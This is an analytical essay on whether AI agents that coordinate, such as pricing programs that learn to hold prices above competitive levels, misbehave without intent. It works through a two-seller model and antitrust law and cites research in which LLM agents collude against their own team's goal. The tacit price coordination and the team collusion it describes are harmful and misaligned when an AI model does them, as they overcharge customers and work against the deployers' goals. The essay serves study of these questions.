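# Does coordination among AI agents need intent to count as misbehavior?

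## Coordination that nobody agreed to

Emergent coordination occurs when the behavior of AI agents lines up without anyone instructing it, as a result of their learning, their training or their responses to one another. It can occur among agents that bid in auctions or draw on a shared resource, but competition lawyers and economists have analyzed it in most detail for pricing. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing software for decades. Competition authorities worldwide condemn price-fixing between people, and in the United States executives go to prison for it. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how to judge cases where two programs set the same high price without any agreement between people.

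In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) imagines two online booksellers with the same stock and thin margins. The manager of one shop buys a program that tries out pricing rules and keeps whichever earns most. She doesn't understand how it works, only that its developer promises highly profitable pricing. The manager of the other shop, unaware of this, buys a similar program. Both shops earn slightly less for a while, but then prices and profits rise and settle above their old levels. Pleased with the results, both managers keep their programs. The managers have not communicated with each other, and neither have the programs, which use past prices, sales and other data that any competitor might use.

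Harrington offers this as a supposition and leaves open how easily it would happen in a real market. If it did happen, readers would pay more for books, and it is hard to say who wronged them. The managers bought software for the ordinary purpose of raising profits, the developers sold what they advertised, and the programs adjusted prices in response to sales.

### A market with two sellers

A small worked market makes the incentives visible. Sellers A and B set prices at the same time, round after round. Producing costs them nothing, and in each round a seller's sales are

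sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

A seller who raises its price by one therefore loses two units of sales, one of which goes to the rival.

If A takes B's price as given, A's profit (its price times its sales) is highest when it charges 3 plus a quarter of B's price. The same holds for B, so both maximize their profit only when each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32. This is the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round (in game theory, the one-shot Nash equilibrium). It is above cost, which is zero here, because some customers stay with a seller that charges slightly more.

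The sellers could both earn more by coordinating. If both charge the same price *p*, each sells 12 − *p* and earns *p*(12 − *p*), which is largest at a price of 6. A monopolist owning both shops would charge 6. Any price that the sellers hold above 4 is supracompetitive.

| A's price | B's price | A's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 35 | 35 |
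| 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 40.5 | 27 |

The last row shows why a price of 6 is hard to sustain. When B charges 6, A's best single-round reply is 4.5, which raises A's profit to 40.5 and cuts B's to 27. B has the same incentive to undercut A, so neither seller would charge 6 if they met only once.

Repetition changes the calculation. Let each seller follow this rule: charge 6 as long as both have always charged 6, and after any price cut charge 4 forever. Undercutting now brings a single gain of 4.5 (40.5 instead of 36) and costs 4 in every later round (32 instead of 36). Write δ for the discount factor, the worth today of one unit of profit in the next round. Staying at 6 pays as long as

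36 / (1 − δ) ≥ 40.5 + 32δ / (1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 4.5 / 8.5, or about 0.53. The threat is believable because 4 is each seller's best reply to 4, so neither has a reason to back out of carrying it through.

Milder threats can also work. Two rounds at price 4 followed by a return to 6 are enough if δ is at least 0.67. One round is never enough, because it costs the undercutter at most 4, less than the 4.5 gained by undercutting. A price of 5 is easier to sustain than 6, since the permanent threat works once δ reaches 0.27. The value of δ depends on how long a round lasts. A seller who reprices once a year may care much less about next round's profit than this one's, while for a program that reprices every minute the two are worth practically the same. Fast repricing also reduces the gain from undercutting. The competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence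 & Collusion*, argue that when a rival's software detects a price cut and matches it at once, the discounter wins few extra customers and has little reason to cut prices.

Researchers often report a collusion index, which is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that sellers capture. At a price of 5, each seller earns 35, so the index is (35 − 32) / (36 − 32) = 0.75. The price has risen only half of the way from 4 to 6, but profit has risen three quarters of the way because the profit curve flattens near its top. An index near 1 is compatible with almost any explanation of how the sellers reached that profit.

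### Explicit and tacit collusion

In explicit collusion, sellers exchange promises. In tacit collusion, which US courts call conscious parallelism, they keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, by watching and responding to each other's prices. Gas stations are the usual example. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi recounts a 2011 case in which plaintiffs accused four of the nine stations on Martha's Vineyard of fixing prices, which averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on nearby Cape Cod. The court had no evidence of an express agreement, and explained that stations that can see each other's signs can follow a price leader's increases without one. The distinction matters because the US ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, which courts describe as a "meeting of minds."

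In economic terms, both forms use a reward-punishment strategy, a rule that answers a rival's high price with a high price and a rival's price cut with a cut, so that undercutting is unprofitable. The threat to go back to 4 forever is one such rule. Harrington defines collusion as the use of these strategies, not as high prices themselves. Under this definition, sellers who persuade a government to impose a price floor charge high prices without colluding. Prices that rise together do not prove collusion either, because every bookseller may independently raise prices in the same week when paper becomes more expensive.

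Punishment is hard to tell from an ordinary reply by looking at prices. Suppose sellers A and B have both been charging 6, and B drops to 4.5. A would cut its price to 4 to punish B, or to 4.125 if it only wanted the most profit against B's new price. An outsider who sees A's price fall to about 4 therefore learns very little. A's price is more revealing when B charges 6 and A also charges 6, even though A could earn 40.5 by charging 4.5.

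High prices can also arise without threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports on a mathematical result in which one seller picks prices at random using fixed odds, ignoring its rival, while the other uses a well-behaved learning algorithm. Customers end up paying high prices, and neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm. The computer scientist Jason Hartline told the magazine that this is not algorithmic collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing".

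### Agents that learn and agents that use language

Many of the experiments on this subject use Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which an agent learns by trial and error the long-run value of each action in each situation. For a pricing agent the situation, or state, might be the two prices from the previous round. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q, for every pairing of a state and a price. If A and B may charge only 4 or 6, there are four possible states and two prices, so the whole "mind" of the agent is eight numbers. In each round it usually picks the price with the highest number for the current state, and now and then it tries another price to see what happens. Then it updates the entry it has just used:

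Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a is the price charged, r is the profit earned, s′ is the next state, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Each update moves the old estimate a little toward the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price available in the next state.

Suppose B follows the permanent-punishment rule, δ is 0.9, and A's table includes 4.5 as a possible price. After enough trials, A's entry for charging 6 when both charged 6 approaches 36 / (1 − 0.9) = 360. Its entry for undercutting to 4.5 approaches 40.5 + 0.9 × 320 = 328.5, where 320 is the value of earning 32 in every round from then on. So A charges 6. It behaves like a loyal cartel member, although it represents no promise or threat, and represents its competitor only as a price recorded in the state.

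That example is slightly simplified, because B's rule stayed fixed while A learned. Harrington points out that when two agents learn at once, each faces a rival whose behavior keeps changing, and no theorem guarantees that they will settle, or where. They may end up at the competitive price or with rules that reward and punish.

An LLM agent is a large language model that is given a goal and takes actions, such as setting prices, over many steps. Its deployer instructs it in ordinary sentences ("maximize profit over the long run"), and it can write out a plan before it acts. A Q-learner starts with an empty or arbitrary table, whereas a language model starts with what it learned from its training text, which includes a good deal about price wars and how firms avoid them. *AI and collusion* (2026), a review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reports that businesses' current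 use of such agents may be modest but that interest is rising fast. It warns that agents left to set prices on their own could in theory learn to coordinate without any human instructing them to.

### Five ways for software to align prices

Ezrachi and Stucke sorted the possibilities into four scenarios, and regulators and scholars have used their names ever since.

In the *messenger* scenario, people collude and use software to carry out the plan. The managers of A and B agree on a price of 6 and program their computers to charge it and to watch for cheating. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, pleaded guilty in 2015 to a scheme of this kind. Ezrachi and Stucke also include an older case in which the US government accused airlines of bargaining through a shared fare database. An airline could propose an increase by attaching first and last ticket dates to fares, see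 whether the others filed the same increase, and withdraw it if they did not.

In the *hub-and-spoke* scenario, sellers A and B buy pricing from the same vendor, which may see data from both and recommends a price of 6 to both. Each seller clearly has an agreement with the vendor, but it is harder to tell whether the sellers have one with each other. Ezrachi and Stucke would first look at the software's design. If the vendor built it to help its users collude, they see a classic conspiracy. If not, they would consider the likely effects and evidence of what the firms wanted from it.

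With a *predictable agent*, A's manager programs a rule that follows price rises and matches price cuts, knowing that B's manager can see the advantage of a similar rule. The two managers have no common supplier and no contact. Tacit collusion then occurs both among the people who choose the programs and among the programs in the market.

In the *digital eye* scenario, the deployer sets only a target, such as profit, and a self-learning system works out how to reach it. Harrington's booksellers are an example. The system's developers may foresee tacit collusion as one of many possible outcomes without knowing when it would occur, how likely it is or how long it would last.

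Schwartz (2026), in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms*, adds a fifth scenario that needs much less technology. A *gullible agent* copies a rival's price or keeps a fixed distance from it. Suppose that in the two-seller market, B's program instantly matches A's price. A's sales become 12 − 2*p* + *p*, or 12 − *p*, which is the same curve a monopolist would face. A's most profitable price is now 6, and any program that can compare profits at different prices will find it. A would choose 6 even if it gave future profits no weight. If B's program instead undercuts A by 5 percent, customers benefit only a little. A's best price is then 5.71, B charges 5.43, and both earn more than they would at the competitive price.

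In 2011 one Amazon bookseller priced a biology book about flies at 1.270589 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each daily cycle raised both prices by about 27%. The book reached $23,698,655.93, and Schwartz estimates that nearly two months passed before either seller noticed. Schwartz worries that the same two programs with a price ceiling, which most commercial repricing tools offer, would raise prices to the top of the plausible range and keep them there without attracting attention. Schwartz also cites 2015 research which found that about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling items had sellers whose software tracked competitors' prices.

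### Whose intent, and intent to do what

Schwartz distinguishes the gullible agent from the predictable agent only by whether the users meant their programs to collude. The code may be identical in both cases, so the distinction depends heavily on what "meant" covers and whose intent it refers to.

The intent could belong to the developer who builds or trains an agent, the firm or person that deploys it, or the agent itself. Their aims can differ. A vendor might design shared software to raise rents across a city, while each landlord who subscribes wants only to save an afternoon's work. Conversely, a developer might write a price-matching rule to help shops keep prices low, and a deployer might choose it because rivals will follow price increases.

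Whether the agent itself can understand that it is coordinating is contested. Harrington doubts that a pricing program can have the kind of understanding that courts look for, and draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese correctly answers questions he doesn't understand by following a rulebook for arranging Chinese symbols. Two programs might likewise coordinate without understanding that they do so. Harrington adds that even if each program had some understanding, a *mutual* understanding would require each to attribute thoughts to the other. This argument is persuasive for a program that consists of eight numbers in a table. It is less clearly persuasive for a language model that writes "if I cut my price, the other seller will retaliate" and then keeps its price unchanged, although that sentence may not reflect what produced the price.

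Each party may also intend the result, foresee it without intending it, or do neither. A person intends a high price if they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to profit. They foresee it if they expect it, or see it as a real possibility, while aiming at something else. They can also cause it without thinking about it at all. Suppose three managers each install the same copying program at shop B. The first wants A to raise its price and knows that copying will encourage this. The second wants to stop checking prices by hand, but has read that copiers' prices tend to drift upward. The third has never considered how copying might affect prices. In all three cases the price goes to 6 and the collusion index to 1, and nobody could tell the managers apart by inspecting the code or the sales figures.

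A wish for profit cannot distinguish sellers who coordinate from sellers who compete hard, since both have it. If intent is to matter, it has to be aimed at something narrower, such as getting a rival to hold back.

People who disagree about the two sellers are mostly applying different tests. Under an agreement test, coordination is misbehavior only if the firms committed themselves to a common scheme. Under an outcome test, it is misbehavior if prices stay above the competitive level, whatever the cause. Under a mechanism test, it is misbehavior if the agents keep prices up through strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. Under a foreseeability test, deployers are answerable for coordination they could reasonably have expected and prevented. Under an aims test, the answer depends on whether the agent itself was pursuing coordination, whatever its developer and deployer intended.

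## The view that there is no violation without an agreement

Under the agreement test, sellers A and B can both charge 6 for years without breaking the law, as long as neither has made a commitment to the other. US law applies this test by default. The test's defenders accept that this pricing harms customers, but argue that courts would do more harm by trying to stop it.

The rule comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Courts read the three nouns together as requiring concerted action, meaning that the parties acted together under some form of agreement. The plaintiff must also show that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably, as the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.*, a case about hotel pricing software that it allowed to proceed.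 For most agreements, judges weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. They skip that weighing when competitors agree to fix prices, because such agreements almost always do harm. A pricing case can therefore depend almost entirely on whether there was an agreement.

### Why parallel conduct is not enough

A leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp.* (1954). The Crest was a modern cinema in a shopping district six miles from downtown Baltimore. Its owner asked the big film distributors, one at a time, for the right to show films on first release. They all refused and kept those films for eight downtown theaters. The owner sued them for conspiracy but had no direct evidence of an agreement. The distributors gave similar business reasons for refusing. They said the Crest could draw on less than a tenth of the audience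 of a downtown theater, and that no downtown theater would consent to a competitor showing the same film at the same time.

A jury sided with the distributors, and the owner argued that the judge should not have left the question to a jury, but the Court disagreed. Jurors may treat parallel behavior as evidence of an agreement, but the behavior is not an offense in itself. The Court reached this conclusion even though the same distributors had conspired over first runs in other cities a few years before.

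Each distributor might have turned the Crest down regardless of what the others did. Gas stations that watch each other's signs are a harder case, because each one's price does depend on the others'. In its 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, the Supreme Court described how firms in such markets recognize their shared interests and arrive at prices above the competitive level, and it called this process "not in itself unlawful." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1999) also acknowledged, in a paper for the OECD, that interdependence among a few sellers can raise prices above that level without any illegal agreement.

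In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule at the start of a lawsuit. Telephone customers alleged that four regional companies, which together had 90 percent or more of local service, had agreed to obstruct new competitors and stay out of each other's territories. The customers pointed to the companies' similar behavior and quoted one chief executive's remark that invading a neighbor's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court threw the case out before the customers could demand any documents. It reasoned that parallel conduct is consistent with a conspiracy, but just as consistent with firms that read the market the same way and act alone, so a complaint needs facts that suggest an agreement. The justices also worried that searching for evidence in an antitrust case is expensive enough to make defendants settle weak claims.

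### Plus factors

Since conspirators rarely leave a written contract, courts let plaintiffs prove an agreement indirectly. Parallel conduct is not enough, so the plaintiff must also show further evidence of an agreement, known as "plus factors". There is no complete list of these, but the following are common.

| Evidence | What it is meant to show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to fix prices | The sellers stood to gain from a common plan | Any seller with few rivals would gain from higher prices |
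| Conduct against a seller's own interest | The seller was counting on its rivals to do the same | Holding a high price can pay if rivals would match a cut |
| An invitation to collude | One seller proposed a common plan | The others may have ignored it |
| Private exchange of prices or plans | The sellers had a way to settle terms and catch cheats | Some exchanges make a market work better |
| Meetings or assurances | The sellers committed themselves to one another | Competitors also meet for legitimate reasons |

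Motive and apparent conduct against self-interest don't by themselves prove an agreement. Even without one, A may profit most by matching B's price of 6, if A expects B to punish a cut and cares enough about later profits. A lawyer could still present A's failure to undercut B as a sacrifice that only an agreement explains. Page (2017), in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act*, observes that most plus factors identify markets where sellers could coordinate silently, but don't show that the sellers in question did anything more. Some courts therefore give the most weight to signs of a traditional conspiracy.

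Even so, it is unclear what counts as an agreement. In *Twombly*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its old phrase that an agreement may be "tacit or express," though the same opinion treats conscious parallelism as lawful. One federal judge called the word "tacit" there a mistake. Page thinks the phrase still makes sense if rivals reach a tacit agreement by consciously communicating in ways that don't benefit consumers and that courts can identify and deter. Sethi illustrates the idea with a private dinner for real-estate brokers in Washington, D.C. The host announced that he was raising his commission from six percent to seven and did not care what the others did. Several of them followed. Nobody promised anything, but only competitors heard the announcement, so it couldn't have helped home sellers shop around. A price on a gas station sign, by contrast, informs drivers as well as competing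 stations.

### Turner's argument

The classic defense of leaving silent coordination alone is a 1962 article by the legal scholar Donald Turner. It starts with how a price cut affects other sellers. If one of a hundred equal sellers cuts its price and doubles its sales at the others' expense, each of the other ninety-nine loses about one percent of its business and may hardly notice. If one of three equal sellers does the same, the other two each lose half of theirs and will respond.

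A seller in the small market knows this before it acts, and ignoring its rivals' likely response would be as irrational as ignoring the cost of materials. Turner therefore argued that it behaves exactly as a seller in a crowded market does. Both choose the most profitable price given the facts they face, and for the seller in the small market those facts include how rivals will react.

Turner conceded that people can signal agreement by actions as well as words, and he saw no linguistic reason to exclude such sellers from the term "agreement". His objection concerned what a court could do after finding them guilty. A judge can order conspirators to stop meeting, but can hardly order a firm to stop thinking about its competitors.

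A judge could write such an order for the two-seller market. "Price as if B will not react" means charging 3 plus a quarter of B's price, and if both sellers obey, they end up charging 4. But to check that they had obeyed, the judge would have to know the 3 and the quarter. Those numbers depend on costs and on how customers respond to prices, so they change whenever either does. A judge who kept them up to date would in effect be setting the price. Richard Posner, who had argued for decades that Section 1 could apply to silent coordination, wrote in 2014 that he had underestimated Turner's doubts about a remedy.

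Sethi divides the case for the default rule into a problem of remedy and a problem of proof. The only remedies in sight are to set firms' prices for them or to stop firms from publishing prices. Lawyers for the Martha's Vineyard gas stations asked whether the plaintiffs would prefer that the stations not post prices at all. An order that hid prices from rivals would also hide them from drivers, who need the signs.

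Prices that move together don't prove an agreement, because they may only reflect shared costs. Even when prices are plainly too high, courts can't tell from the prices alone how the sellers arrived at them. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy against the three big cigarette makers, which controlled about 90 percent of the market. They had changed their list prices only seven times since 1928, identically each time, and had once all raised them to $6.85 per thousand cigarettes on the same day, although their costs were falling. The companies were hardly competing on price, but critics of the ruling point out that the evidence fits companies following each other's prices without an agreement as well as it fits a secret deal. If courts convicted on such evidence alone, a firm with an ordinary reason to raise its price might hesitate whenever a competitor had just done so.

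### Agreement and intent are separate requirements

A price-fixing case can raise questions about intent as well as agreement, and the law treats the two differently. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Wallboard makers had been phoning one another to check the price a competitor was offering a particular customer. They said they needed to know because another statute lets a seller discount selectively to match a rival's offer in good faith. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls raised or stabilized prices, the law presumed that the companies intended that result.

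The Court rejected the instruction. A criminal conviction requires proof of intent. A jury may infer intent from the effect on prices, but it cannot be required to. The justices feared that otherwise businesses would avoid useful conduct close to the limit of what is legal. Knowing that higher prices would probably follow is enough to show intent, even if the defendant had another goal, but recklessness and negligence are not.

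Plaintiffs in civil cases have less to prove, since either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect is enough. In a footnote, the Court also distinguished two intents in any conspiracy: the intent to agree, without which there is no conspiracy, and the intent to achieve the conspiracy's goal. Its ruling dealt only with the second.

If the managers of A and B agree to charge 6, they commit a violation even if their sincere motive is to help both shops survive. Now suppose that they never speak, and B's manager raises the price while privately hoping that A will follow. If A does, there is still no violation, whatever B's manager hoped, because the two made no agreement. The Martha's Vineyard stations won their case even though their own legal brief described their pricing as "cooperative."

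Motive is still useful as evidence. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1918 that knowing what the parties intended may help a court interpret facts and predict consequences. In 2001, the appeals court in the government's case against Microsoft likewise treated a monopolist's intent as relevant only so far as it helps show the likely effect of its conduct. An email that reads "this will stop them discounting" matters because its author probably knows the market.

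Sethi concludes from rulings like these that intent is neither necessary nor sufficient for antitrust liability, so a firm should not escape liability because the pricing program it uses lacks intent. The law professor Michal Gal disagrees about agreements. In a passage Sethi quotes, Gal argues that entering an agreement requires intent and that algorithms have no mental states, so the intent has to come from people, such as a programmer who designs the software to coordinate and a user who chooses it for that reason. Christian Bergqvist and Camila Ringeling likewise describe enforcers in Europe and the United States as looking for the human will behind the software.

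The *Gypsum* footnote helps clarify this dispute. Brandeis was writing about traders who had openly adopted a common rule, and the Microsoft passage is about a monopolist's conduct, so neither court had to decide whether two firms can agree without meaning to. These authorities support Sethi on the intent to raise prices, but they do not settle whether an agreement requires an intent to agree, which is Gal's point. Sethi has a better argument from the doctrine's economic purpose, quoting the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who asks less whether minds met than whether the law should suppress this type of behavior. A judge who accepts that definition can find an agreement without an intent to agree, which a judge who takes "meeting of minds" literally cannot do.

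### Concerted practices in Europe

EU competition law also bans agreements between competitors, but it extends the ban to a looser category called concerted practices. In its 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The firms need not have worked out a plan.

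The category still allows firms to respond to one another. In *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 case about sugar producers, the Court held that each firm must decide its conduct independently, but may adapt intelligently to what its competitors are doing and what it expects them to do. It may not have direct or indirect contact with them if the aim or effect is to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. So a sugar producer may study a rival's price list and match it, but may not phone the rival to disclose its own prices for next month.

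The 1993 *Wood Pulp* decision shows how much proof this takes. Pulp producers announced their quarterly prices to customers in advance, and the prices moved closely together. The European Commission inferred collusion. The Court held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation, and here the openness of the market and its small number of large buyers and sellers offered another. European law thus covers some exchanges that fall short of a US-style agreement, but concertation is still hard to prove, and the law does not prohibit firms from silently adapting to their rivals.

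### Two agents that taught themselves

Harrington's two booksellers pass this test easily. Neither manager knew of the other's program, and they exchanged no assurances. Both had a motive to see prices rise, but every seller has that motive. Page's tacit agreement requires rivals to communicate consciously, and the programs used only information that any competitor might use, though one could argue that they communicated through prices. There is no violation of Section 1 without an agreement, and there would be no crime in any case without knowledge of the likely effect. The separate FTC Act reaches some one-sided conduct, but the *Ethyl* decision requires some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose, and neither manager had one. The result would probably be the same in Europe, because the booksellers had no contact.

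Many writers who describe this result regret it. Harrington, for example, concludes that current US law does not cover such programs and proposes changing the law. The reasons for accepting the result are mostly Turner's, applied to software. It is hard to name anything the managers did that a law-abiding shopkeeper should have avoided. Programs that respond to competitors' prices also help shops cut prices quickly, and a shop might go back to pricing by hand if it risked a lawsuit whenever its program settled on the same high price as a rival's. Antitrust plaintiffs can claim triple damages, which is a heavy penalty for an outcome that nobody chose or knew about. If the harm proves serious, legislators can write a rule for pricing software and announce it in advance.

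One objection to this view is that customers suffer the same harm with or without an agreement. At a price of 4, the two shops sell 16 books between them. At 6 they sell 12, so readers pay 50% more per book and buy four fewer. The managers could go to prison if they had agreed on 6, but they keep the money because their programs found that price by trial and error. The rule also rewards firms for replacing illegal agreements with software, since the better a program coordinates, the less its owner needs an agreement.

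The default rule also did less harm when silent coordination was difficult. In *Brooke Group* the Supreme Court said such coordination was hard even for a disciplined group of sellers. If programs coordinate easily, the same rule allows more overcharging. Turner's argument cannot settle how often they do, which is a factual question.

How far the objection reaches depends on why silent coordination is lawful. Courts have said, sometimes in the same sentence, that it is not an agreement and that they have no remedy for it. If it is lawful because of what "agreement" means, two self-taught pricing programs are as free to coordinate as two gas stations, however much they cost their customers. But if the reason is the difficulty of proving and remedying it, the exemption lasts only as long as those problems do. Sethi argues that software removes them, because experts can examine or test a pricing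 program and a judge can order a firm to change it without specifying a price.

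## The view that outcomes decide

When the price in the two-seller market rises from 4 to 6, book buyers lose 28 in every round. They pay 2 more for each of the 12 books they still buy, or 24, and lose a benefit worth 4 in total from the four books they no longer buy. The sellers gain only 8, and no one receives the other 20. These figures are the same whether the managers agreed on 6 in a hotel room, followed each other's price changes, or installed programs that found the price by trial and error. Supporters of an outcome test conclude that courts should look at what happened to prices rather than whether anyone talked.

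Richard Posner, then a law professor, made this case in 1969 against Turner, who thought that courts had no workable remedy for silent coordination. *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep* (Panner, 2018) describes two main points of disagreement. Posner relied on newer work by the economist George Stigler, which suggested that a few sellers don't arrive at the monopoly price automatically but have to coordinate somehow, so they can also choose not to. Posner also thought the remedy was easier than Turner believed, because rational people won't hold back output if the penalty is high enough. In a later book he wrote that, economically, it is only "a detail" whether sellers organize their scheme in a way that leaves evidence of communication.

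Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). He compares the usual focus on agreements with what he calls a direct approach, in which a court would ask whether the sellers successfully coordinated to raise prices and would penalize them if the evidence was strong enough. Talk between the sellers would be useful evidence, but the court could find against them without it.

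Kaplow (2011) points out in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* that economists use the same theory for secret cartels and for silent coordination. In both cases, sellers can't go to court to enforce a promise, so they rely on the threat of later price cuts. In the two-seller market, that threat works equally well whether the managers have discussed it or have never met.

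The direct approach is narrower than a ban on high prices. Kaplow would not penalize a seller whose price is high because its costs are high, or because its customers are loyal and it would charge the same whatever its rivals did. Some defenders of the default rule object that a lawful monopolist may charge 6, so two lawful competitors should be free to charge 6 too. Kaplow replies that, by the same reasoning, cartels would be legal. A monopolist may also have earned its profit by offering a better product, whereas coordinating sellers profit by not competing.

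### The paradox of proof

Kaplow's most original objection to the agreement test concerns cases where prices are clearly too high but there is no direct evidence of a secret meeting, so the court must infer from the circumstances whether the sellers communicated.

Suppose a judge has equally good evidence of coordinated prices in two markets. One has two sellers, identical products and public prices. The other has nine sellers, varied products and private discounts. The nine sellers could hardly have coordinated without talking, so the judge may infer that they did and hold them liable. The judge does not hold the two sellers liable, because they could have coordinated without talking.

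Kaplow calls this a paradox of proof, since the sellers escape by having found coordination easy. He argues that a penalty would do the most good in the two-seller market, because prices there are likely to rise further and stay up longer, and the court is less likely to be punishing sellers who were really competing. The paradox depends on the common assumption that a few sellers can coordinate without talking, but Kaplow notes that prosecutors have found elaborate secret communications even in very concentrated industries. If pricing software makes silent coordination easier, though, more markets will resemble the two-seller market, and more defendants will be able to say that they had no need to talk.

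### Measuring results when nobody can read the reasoning

Researchers who study LLM agents have a further reason to look at outcomes. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models set prices in a simulated market. They argue that nobody can fully trace how such a model turns its inputs into a price, and that a firm using one knows no more than a researcher does. They looked for suggestive patterns in the agents' written reasoning but don't treat that reasoning as an explanation of the prices. They call measuring the outcome "the only currently feasible diagnostic." They add that nobody can verify how human executives reach their prices either, and that customers are harmed by the price, not the thinking behind it.

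Their test requires prices to settle above the competitive price. Stability isn't enough by itself, because competing sellers' prices also settle.

The argument is a convincing warning against relying on what an agent writes about itself, but it doesn't show that price is the only evidence available. A researcher who can't read an agent's reasoning can still change a rival's price and watch how the agent responds. Keppo and colleagues could also calculate the competitive price exactly because they had written the rules for costs and demand themselves, an advantage that courts lack.

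The same approach appears in research on agents that are supposed to cooperate. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, study teams of LLM agents that share out jobs, such as software tickets or hospital patient transfers. Here the worry is that some members of the team will work together against its common goal. The researchers give the whole team a score to maximize and measure regret, which is how far the team falls short of the best score it could have reached. Two or more agents count as collusive at a chosen threshold Δ if

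best team score − team score with the group's choices ≥ Δ,

with the other agents' choices held at a baseline.

Suppose three agents each choose one of three tickets. Fixing a serious bug is worth 10 points to the team, writing a test is worth 6 and writing a page of documentation is worth 4. A ticket counts only once, even if two agents take it, so the best score is 20, with every ticket done. If agents A and B both choose the easy documentation while C still does the test, the team scores 10. The regret is 20 − 10 = 10, so A and B are collusive at any threshold up to 10.

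The number is the same whether A and B planned this in private messages or each misread the ticket list. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also have a language model read the agents' conversations and judge whether the agents were colluding. The two measures can give different results. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper." They conclude that neither actions nor conversations are enough on their own.

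Regret also depends on the standard of comparison. A real team isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, so in practice the researchers compare its score with what the team achieves in normal operation. If a normal team scores 16 on the tickets, the regret falls from 10 to 6, and an auditor with a threshold of 8 would clear A and B. The team's designer has at least written down what counts as a good result, whereas in a market for books someone has to estimate it.

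### Why a price of 6 proves nothing by itself

So far, books in the two-seller market have cost nothing to produce. If each book instead costs *c* to produce, a seller's best single-round price is 3 + *c*/2 plus a quarter of its rival's price. The competitive price is then 4 + 2*c*/3, and the monopoly price is 6 + *c*/2. In the table, both sellers always charge 6 and sell six books each.

| Cost per book | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Each seller's profit at 6 | Collusion index at 6 |
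|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 36 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 6.75 | 27 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 18 | 0 |

An outsider who sees only prices and sales can't tell these markets apart. In the first, the sellers charge the monopoly price. In the last, they compete as hard as they can in a single round, and either would lose money by cutting its price.

An outcome test therefore requires good information about the cost of producing one more unit, which Kaplow acknowledges is often hard to measure. An investigator may treat an expense as fixed when it actually grows with sales, leave out a share of costs common to several products, or overlook how expensive extra output becomes when a factory is nearly full. These mistakes all make honest sellers look guilty. If books cost 3 and the investigator counts only 1.5, the competitive price appears to be 5 instead of 6, and sellers charging 6 seem to be overcharging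 by 1. Kaplow suggests counting doubtful costs in the sellers' favor and requiring a larger gap between price and cost. That protects more innocent sellers, but it also misses more cases of modest coordination.

An economist who doesn't know the full cost of a book might still distinguish competitive from monopoly pricing by seeing how the price responds to a change in cost. If the cost rises by 0.6, the competitive price rises by 0.4 and the monopoly price by only 0.3. The difference is small, however, and these figures depend on the straight-line demand assumed here. Kaplow says that such methods often rest on strong assumptions about costs and demand that economists may be unable to test directly.

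A sudden collapse in prices is stronger evidence of coordination. If neither costs nor demand has changed, the most likely explanation is a price war after a period of coordination. But programs that coordinate smoothly may never have a price war, which would leave no collapse to detect.

A steep price rise can have an innocent explanation even when costs are falling. Between 2005 and late 2008, the four big US wireless carriers raised the price of a single text message from a common price of 5 cents to 20 cents while their costs fell. Panner, who represented Verizon when customers sued, argues that this wasn't even tacit collusion. Most people were moving to monthly bundles of messages, and a higher price for single texts encouraged the rest to switch, so a carrier could profit from the increase whether or not its rivals copied it. For much of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than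 Sprint, and one of its executives remarked that the low price wasn't increasing its market share. Panner had a client to defend, but the example shows that an investigator needs to know what each seller would have done alone, as well as what its product cost.

Kaplow would look for the answer in the firms' records. A firm that raises its price usually has cost forecasts, memos or meeting notes that explain why, and several firms would struggle to invent matching stories about a cost increase that never happened. He expects such records to remain useful as long as many employees take part in pricing decisions. That may not hold when firms hand pricing to software. Harrington's two booksellers would have invoices showing what their books cost, but no memo explaining why the price went up, because no person decided to raise it.

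### Posner's change of mind

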